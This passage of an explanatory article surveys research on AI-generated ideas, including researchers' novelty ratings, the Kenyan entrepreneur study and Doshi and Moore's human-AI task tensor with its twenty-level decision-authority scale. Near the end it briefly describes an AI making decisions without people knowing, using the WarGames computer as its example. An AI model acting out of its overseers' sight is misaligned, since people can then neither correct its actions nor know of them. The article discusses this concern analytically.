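There are good reasons to expect beginners to benefit. A doctoral student may have only two or three possible projects, so one decent suggestion adds a lot. A professor may already have enough projects for a decade, and a new suggestion is worth pursuing only if it beats the best of them. Experienced researchers also have funding, equipment and a reputation tied to a particular line of work, which makes it harder for them to change direction.

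The other explanation is that beginners are less able to spot a bad or old idea. Suppose a suggestion has already appeared in print, and a researcher recognises it only after reading the relevant paper. Someone who has read 80% of the field would mistake such an idea for a new one 20% of the time, while someone who has read 30% would do so 70% of the time. The newcomer would find the AI more original even though both received the same suggestions. Both explanations predict the pattern that Doshi, Tröbinger and Chai found, and telling them apart requires a measure of quality that does not depend on the person who received the idea.

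Evans's results give some support to the second explanation. Senior social scientists were the harshest critics of the AI's ideas, and Evans thought their scepticism was justified because the models did worst in fields with competing theories and a strong dependence on context. But seniority doesn't always protect people from outside influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, gives several examples, including German legal professionals whose sentencing decisions shifted with the roll of loaded dice. In another example, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer's help, and the six most skilled were worse at detecting difficult cancers with it. An experienced researcher might reject an AI's suggestion and still let it affect which questions seem important.

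"Experience" can also mean several things. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, a set of experiments on design work, notes that earlier studies used time on the task, job seniority or even age as proxies for expertise. A senior researcher who has just changed fields may know no more of the new literature than a student, despite being older and more senior.

Outside experiments, scientists often ask for suggestions of this kind. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. People looking for a research direction often asked the AI to propose one. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to improve or evaluate it. The experiment with 310 researchers is closer to the first use. Liao, Shan and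 Chatterji all work for OpenAI, one as a contractor. The scientists they studied had joined a special ChatGPT plan, so they were probably keener on AI than most.

### Perceived novelty and better ideas

An idea can seem new because nobody has thought of it, because the reader hasn't seen it before, or because others considered it and saw that it would fail. Ratings collected on first reading do not distinguish between these cases. The same person's ratings can also change over time, as Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) found in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, which collected 7,182 ratings from 57 researchers in two rounds.

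Carrying out an idea is a more demanding test than reviewing it on paper. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), reviewers who did not know the source gave ideas from an LLM an average novelty score of 5.64, against 4.84 for ideas from human experts. The reviewers were judging other people's ideas, so pride of ownership cannot explain the difference. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned projects from either an AI or a person, and reviewers scored the finished work without knowing the source. The AI's ideas had scored higher beforehand, but their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas after the projects were carried out. The drop shows that even specialists' first impressions of an idea can be far from its value. Current models are much stronger and might do better.

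Familiarity can also inflate ratings. Evans found that scientists preferred ideas resembling their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was novel. Suggestions based on a researcher's previous work are likely to benefit from that preference, so personalizing them may raise their ratings without improving the research.

AI can also change which question people ask, which makes it harder to say which ideas are better. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), proposals that a person wrote with an AI scored higher on correctness and soundness than those that two people wrote together. But the two kinds of proposal addressed the same research question in only one of 20 cases, and a sounder proposal might be more or less valuable depending on the question it addresses.

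Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding—But at What Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of grant proposals that two large American universities sent to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation between 2021 and 2025. Scientists who used AI more heavily proposed topics closer to projects that the agencies had recently funded. Dolan's *Scientists who use AI propose less distinctive ideas for federal research grants* (2026) reports that their NIH proposals won funding more often and that the papers that followed were modestly more routine. AI use was not randomly assigned, so scientists with safer projects may simply have used it more. If AI did cause the shift, reviewers were rewarding proposals that together covered less new ground.

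## Dividing tasks between people and AI, and the risks Doshi names

In Doshi's studies, AI suggested plots to writers, ranked business plans and proposed projects to researchers. These uses differ so much that it is hard to say what a result in one implies for another. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025), a chapter written for a handbook on AI and strategy, proposes a scheme for describing all of them in the same terms. Alastair Moore, Doshi's colleague at UCL, has a doctorate in machine learning and has co-founded two companies. When Doshi presented the scheme at the May 2025 talk, Dartmouth Alumni Relations advertised it as a framework for organisations deciding how to adopt generative AI.

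### Eight dimensions of a task

In computing, a tensor is an array of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. Doshi and Moore use the word loosely for a way of placing a task on eight scales at once. They consider one person working with one AI and divide the work into three stages. Formulation sets the task's scope, implementation produces the result, and resolution involves evaluating the result and passing it to whoever needs it.

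| Dimension | What it describes | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Task definition | How clear the task is, from planning a strategy to sorting a list | Formulation |
| AI integration | Whether the AI replaces a person's effort or adds to it | Implementation |
| Interaction modality | Whether the work is digital or physical | Implementation |
| Audit requirement | How much checking the process and the output need | Implementation and resolution |
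| Output definition | How clear it is what a finished result should be, from a mind map to a figure in a financial report | Resolution |
| Decision-making authority | Whether the person or the AI decides, and how much the other takes part | Resolution |
| AI structure | Whether the AI is standard or custom-built | All three |
| Human persona | The user's relevant traits, such as ability or experience | All three |

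The dimensions overlap. Doshi and Moore call output definition a corollary of task definition, so a task's place on one scale will often predict its place on the other.

AI integration ranges from complement, which improves the work a person does, to substitute, which does the work in the person's place. Doshi and Moore illustrate the difference with research on call centres. In a study by Jia and colleagues, an AI voice agent acted as a substitute by phoning people to find out whether a financial product interested them, and staff accepted its list of prospects without checking it. In a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, staff held the conversations themselves, and an AI acted as a complement by suggesting replies that they could use or ignore.

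Whether AI counts as a substitute or a complement depends on where a task begins and ends. The voice agent replaced staff on the opening calls, but if a salesperson then phones the interested customers, the same AI complements the job of selling. Doshi and Moore apply the distinction to single tasks, so it does not show whether a whole job will grow or disappear.

### What the AI does, who decides and who checks

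AI integration and output definition together give six functions for AI. As a substitute, AI can handle production, such as finding a fact or writing an email, or idea generation, where it starts the work and a person takes over. Both can have either a clear or a loosely defined result. As a complement, AI can provide assistance, such as criticising a draft, or editing, such as changing the tone of an email, when the result is clear. When the result is less clear, it can offer explanation, such as helping a lawyer understand a new contract, or open-ended exchange, such as companionship.

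Idea generation does not fit neatly into the substitute category. In the short-story experiment, AI replaced the writer's search for a plot, but a person still wrote all eight sentences of the story. There is still some reason to group idea generation with production, because the metaphors in Dong and Yakura's experiment lost variety only when AI supplied them.

Doshi and Moore split decision-making authority into 20 levels, ten with a person in charge and ten with an AI in charge.

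| Role of the party not in charge | Augmentation level (person decides) | Automation level (AI decides) |
|---|---|---|
| Offers many options | 10 | 1 |
| Offers a few options | 9 | 2 |
| Offers one option | 8 | 3 |
| Must approve the decision | 7 | 4 |
| Can veto the decision | 6 | 5 |
| Learns of the decision | 5 | 6 |
| Learns of it on request | 4 | 7 |
| Learns of it if the decision-maker chooses | 3 | 8 |
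| Does not learn of it | 2 | 9 |
| Gives no assistance | 1 | 10 |

A doctor who chooses from a few treatments suggested by an AI is at augmentation level 9. If the AI chooses and the doctor can only veto its choice, this is automation level 5. The scale overlaps with an older one by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). Doshi and Moore add the option of giving either the human or the AI the right to decide, whereas people discussing augmentation and automation usually assume that the human has it.

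The levels describe how much the other party takes part, not how much influence it has. Someone who receives ten options has to compare them, while someone who receives a single recommendation may just accept it. The scale counts ten options as more augmentation than one, yet Doshi and Moore informally call a single option "high-level decision support" and many options "low-level". Extra options are also less useful when they share the same errors, as with the panels of AI judges.

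The audit requirement divides tasks into four types. In an open exchange, such as casual conversation, neither the process nor the output needs checking. Ideas for a piece of writing are a verifiable application, because a writer can judge them without knowing how the AI produced them. In a process exploration, only the process matters. For example, someone learning to negotiate may want to see how an AI adviser arrives at a position, even if nobody can check the position itself. In an expert application, both the process and the output need checking. Code for an economic model can run without errors and still contain a wrong assumption about how the market works, so somebody has to examine the assumptions as well as the result.

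### Weaker writers and stronger entrepreneurs

Doshi and Moore use the scheme to explain why two experiments seem to give conflicting results about who benefits from AI. In the story experiment, the less creative writers gained most from AI ideas. Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found the opposite among small-business owners in Kenya.

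Otis and colleagues randomly gave 322 business owners access to a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. Another 318 received links to business training guides, which they appear to have ignored. The assistant answered questions with three to five suggestions, and owners could ask for more detail about any of them. The researchers surveyed both groups about revenue and profit three times before access began and four times afterwards.

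*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, in the abstract of its published version, reports no clear average effect. Owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, and those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger, with a p-value of 0.02 compared with 0.09 for the gain, after Otis and colleagues corrected for testing several results at once. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect. Doshi and Moore summarise the study as showing that advice largely benefits the best entrepreneurs. This understates the contrast with the stronger writers, who merely gained little from AI, because the weaker entrepreneurs were worse off with it.

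Doshi and Moore suggest that three differences between the tasks could explain this. In their description, the story task was well-defined, the ideas needed little checking, and the AI was general-purpose. The task of improving a business was less defined, the advice needed a lot of checking, and the AI had special instructions for the job. Weaker writers could use an idea freely to get started, while entrepreneurs needed to know enough to judge the advice.

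Some of these placements are debatable. Doshi and Moore list clear evaluation criteria as one mark of a well-defined task, and profit is a clearer criterion than the quality of a story. They also treat the story ideas as needing little checking, although elsewhere in the chapter they use ideas for writing as their example of a task whose output does need checking. If two people can place the same experiment at different points on a scale, they can make the scale fit almost any result after the fact.

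Even if the placements are right, two experiments cannot show which of the three differences matters, since any one of them, or any combination, could explain the results. The studies also differed in other ways. The writers spent a short time on one story, while the entrepreneurs ran their businesses for months. The writing study measured ability with a word test and success by readers' ratings, while the business study used past revenue and profit for ability and money for success. The scheme is therefore a hypothesis, and Doshi and Moore present it as one, calling their explanation plausible.

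The Kenyan experiment offers some support for the part about checking. Otis and colleagues found that the gap appeared to come from which advice owners chose to follow, rather than from their questions or the assistant's answers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* gives examples of good choices. One cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner started selling cold sodas to waiting customers. Weaker owners more often chose generic measures such as discounts, which can reduce profit without bringing in enough new business.

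A simple model shows how both patterns could arise. Suppose a person follows whichever of five suggestions looks best. The suggestions' true effects have mean m and standard deviation s, and r is the correlation between how good they look to this person and how good they are. The person's own idea would have had effect b. If appearances and effects follow a normal distribution, the expected gain from using AI is

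gain = m + 1.16 × r × s − b

where 1.16 is the average highest value among five draws from a standard normal distribution. If all the suggestions are about equally good, s is close to zero and judgement hardly matters. People with the worst ideas of their own, and so the lowest b, then gain most, as in the story experiment. If some suggestions are excellent and others harmful, r matters much more. With m and b at zero and s at 10%, someone with r = 0.5 gains 5.8%, while someone with r = −0.5, who is drawn to harmful advice, loses 5.8%. These numbers are invented, but Otis and colleagues proposed a similar mechanism, in which differences in selecting and carrying out mixed advice produce large differences in results.

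Researchers could test this by changing only the need for checking, for instance by having experts remove the harmful suggestions before half the entrepreneurs see them. If the weaker entrepreneurs in that half no longer lost money, the need for checking would probably be an important part of the explanation.

The type of work also does not determine who gains. According to the review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), Cao and Bhatia found that AI increased entry into entrepreneurship most among founders without managerial experience or advanced business education. This is compatible with the Kenyan result, because AI could help inexperienced people start a business without helping them run it well.

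### Using the scheme in an organisation

Doshi and Moore suggest that managers find tasks where AI already works well and then try it on nearby tasks in the tensor. To make tasks easier to compare, they provide a chart, called a canvas, that shows where a task falls on every scale.

To use the canvas this way, managers need to know which tasks count as nearby, but the canvas doesn't weight its dimensions by importance. If every scale runs from 0 to 1, a task that differs from a successful one by 0.3 on all eight scales is √(8 × 0.3²), or about 0.85, away. A task that differs by 0.85 only in its need for checking is equally close. An AI that writes good marketing emails could therefore look almost ready to write dosage instructions for patients. Managers could still use the canvas to notice the change in the need for checking if they looked at each scale and not only at the overall distance.

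Doshi and Moore acknowledge that their scheme may leave out dimensions that matter. They also expect developments in AI to change what counts as a task, and they mention a possible system that devises a problem, breaks it into parts and does them all. AI agents already do some of this, often in teams, and a scheme for one person and one AI does not describe them well.

The scheme also leaves out ethics and social welfare. People may want to keep a task that AI does well, to retain the skill or because the work connects them with others. Doshi and Moore say the tensor alone probably cannot determine the best division of work.

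### Skill and learning

Doshi and Moore's most developed warning is that people who let AI do a task for them may never learn enough about it to check the AI's work. They conclude that AI might help people learn when they use it as a complement, with appropriate intention and interaction, and hinder them when they use it as a substitute. They cite research on recruiters and on knowledge workers using AI for unfamiliar skills, but did not test the claim themselves.

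If they are right, early reliance on AI could make people less able to notice its mistakes later. The Kenyan experiment shows how much harm choosing badly among AI suggestions can do, but not that AI weakened anyone's judgement. Doshi and Moore also suggest that society could benefit if people preserve their knowledge of work that AI does, in case the AI fails systematically.

Advice to use AI as a complement may not be enough, because the person who loses the skill is often not the one who chooses how to use the AI. A firm that has AI write its junior analysts' reports saves money immediately, but it bears only part of the loss when they don't learn, because some would have left before becoming experts. Doshi and Moore recognise that incentives may push towards substitution in some areas. Their introduction mentions other researchers' concerns about job security and about weaker incentives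 to invest in skills, but they don't forecast job losses.

This warning applies most clearly to students, who do not yet have the skills they are meant to learn. Doshi addressed a related subject in a 2025 TEDx talk at Westminster School in London, *How to Use AI Without Killing Your Creativity*. The title implies that AI can damage creativity but that people can avoid this by using it well, which fits the chapter's distinction. In Doshi and Moore's terms, AI is a complement when it explains a poem to a student and a substitute when it writes the student's essay.

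### Misuse and decisions made without people

In a Substack post in March 2025, Doshi raised the possibility that malicious actors could combine generative AI with fake news. The classifier from his earlier research might still work against this, because it does not depend on how convincing the writing is. If AI made fake sites more common, the classifier's flags would become more reliable. If 500 of every 10,000 new sites were fake instead of 100, and the classifier's accuracy stayed the same, about 56% of its flags would be right, up from about 20%. But the classifier cannot catch false stories posted on social media or on long-established sites, because posting them there does not require a new web address.

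The chapter also covers AI making decisions without people knowing, which is automation level 9. Doshi and Moore nickname this level "WOPR" after the computer in the 1983 film *WarGames* that begins a weapon launch sequence without informing anyone. In the human equivalent, a person makes a decision without telling the AI, and Doshi and Moore point out that the AI then cannot learn from it. Both cases are in the same row of the scale, but a missing piece of training data is usually a much smaller problem than an action that nobody knows about.

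A higher automation level is not necessarily more dangerous. A company might knowingly choose level 10, full automation, to sort its email, while level 9 can involve concealment in a decision where people should have had a say. The scale also leaves out the stakes of a decision, so a manager would have to consider those separately.

Doshi and Moore attribute the fear of AI acting without human knowledge to "some in the AI community". They cite a paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman about a race to develop AI, and the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk. That statement addresses a broader danger, calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. Doshi and Moore cite it as an example of other people's concern, which does not mean they endorse it. Doshi does not appear to have taken a public position on extinction risk, a pause in AI development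 or AI regulation.
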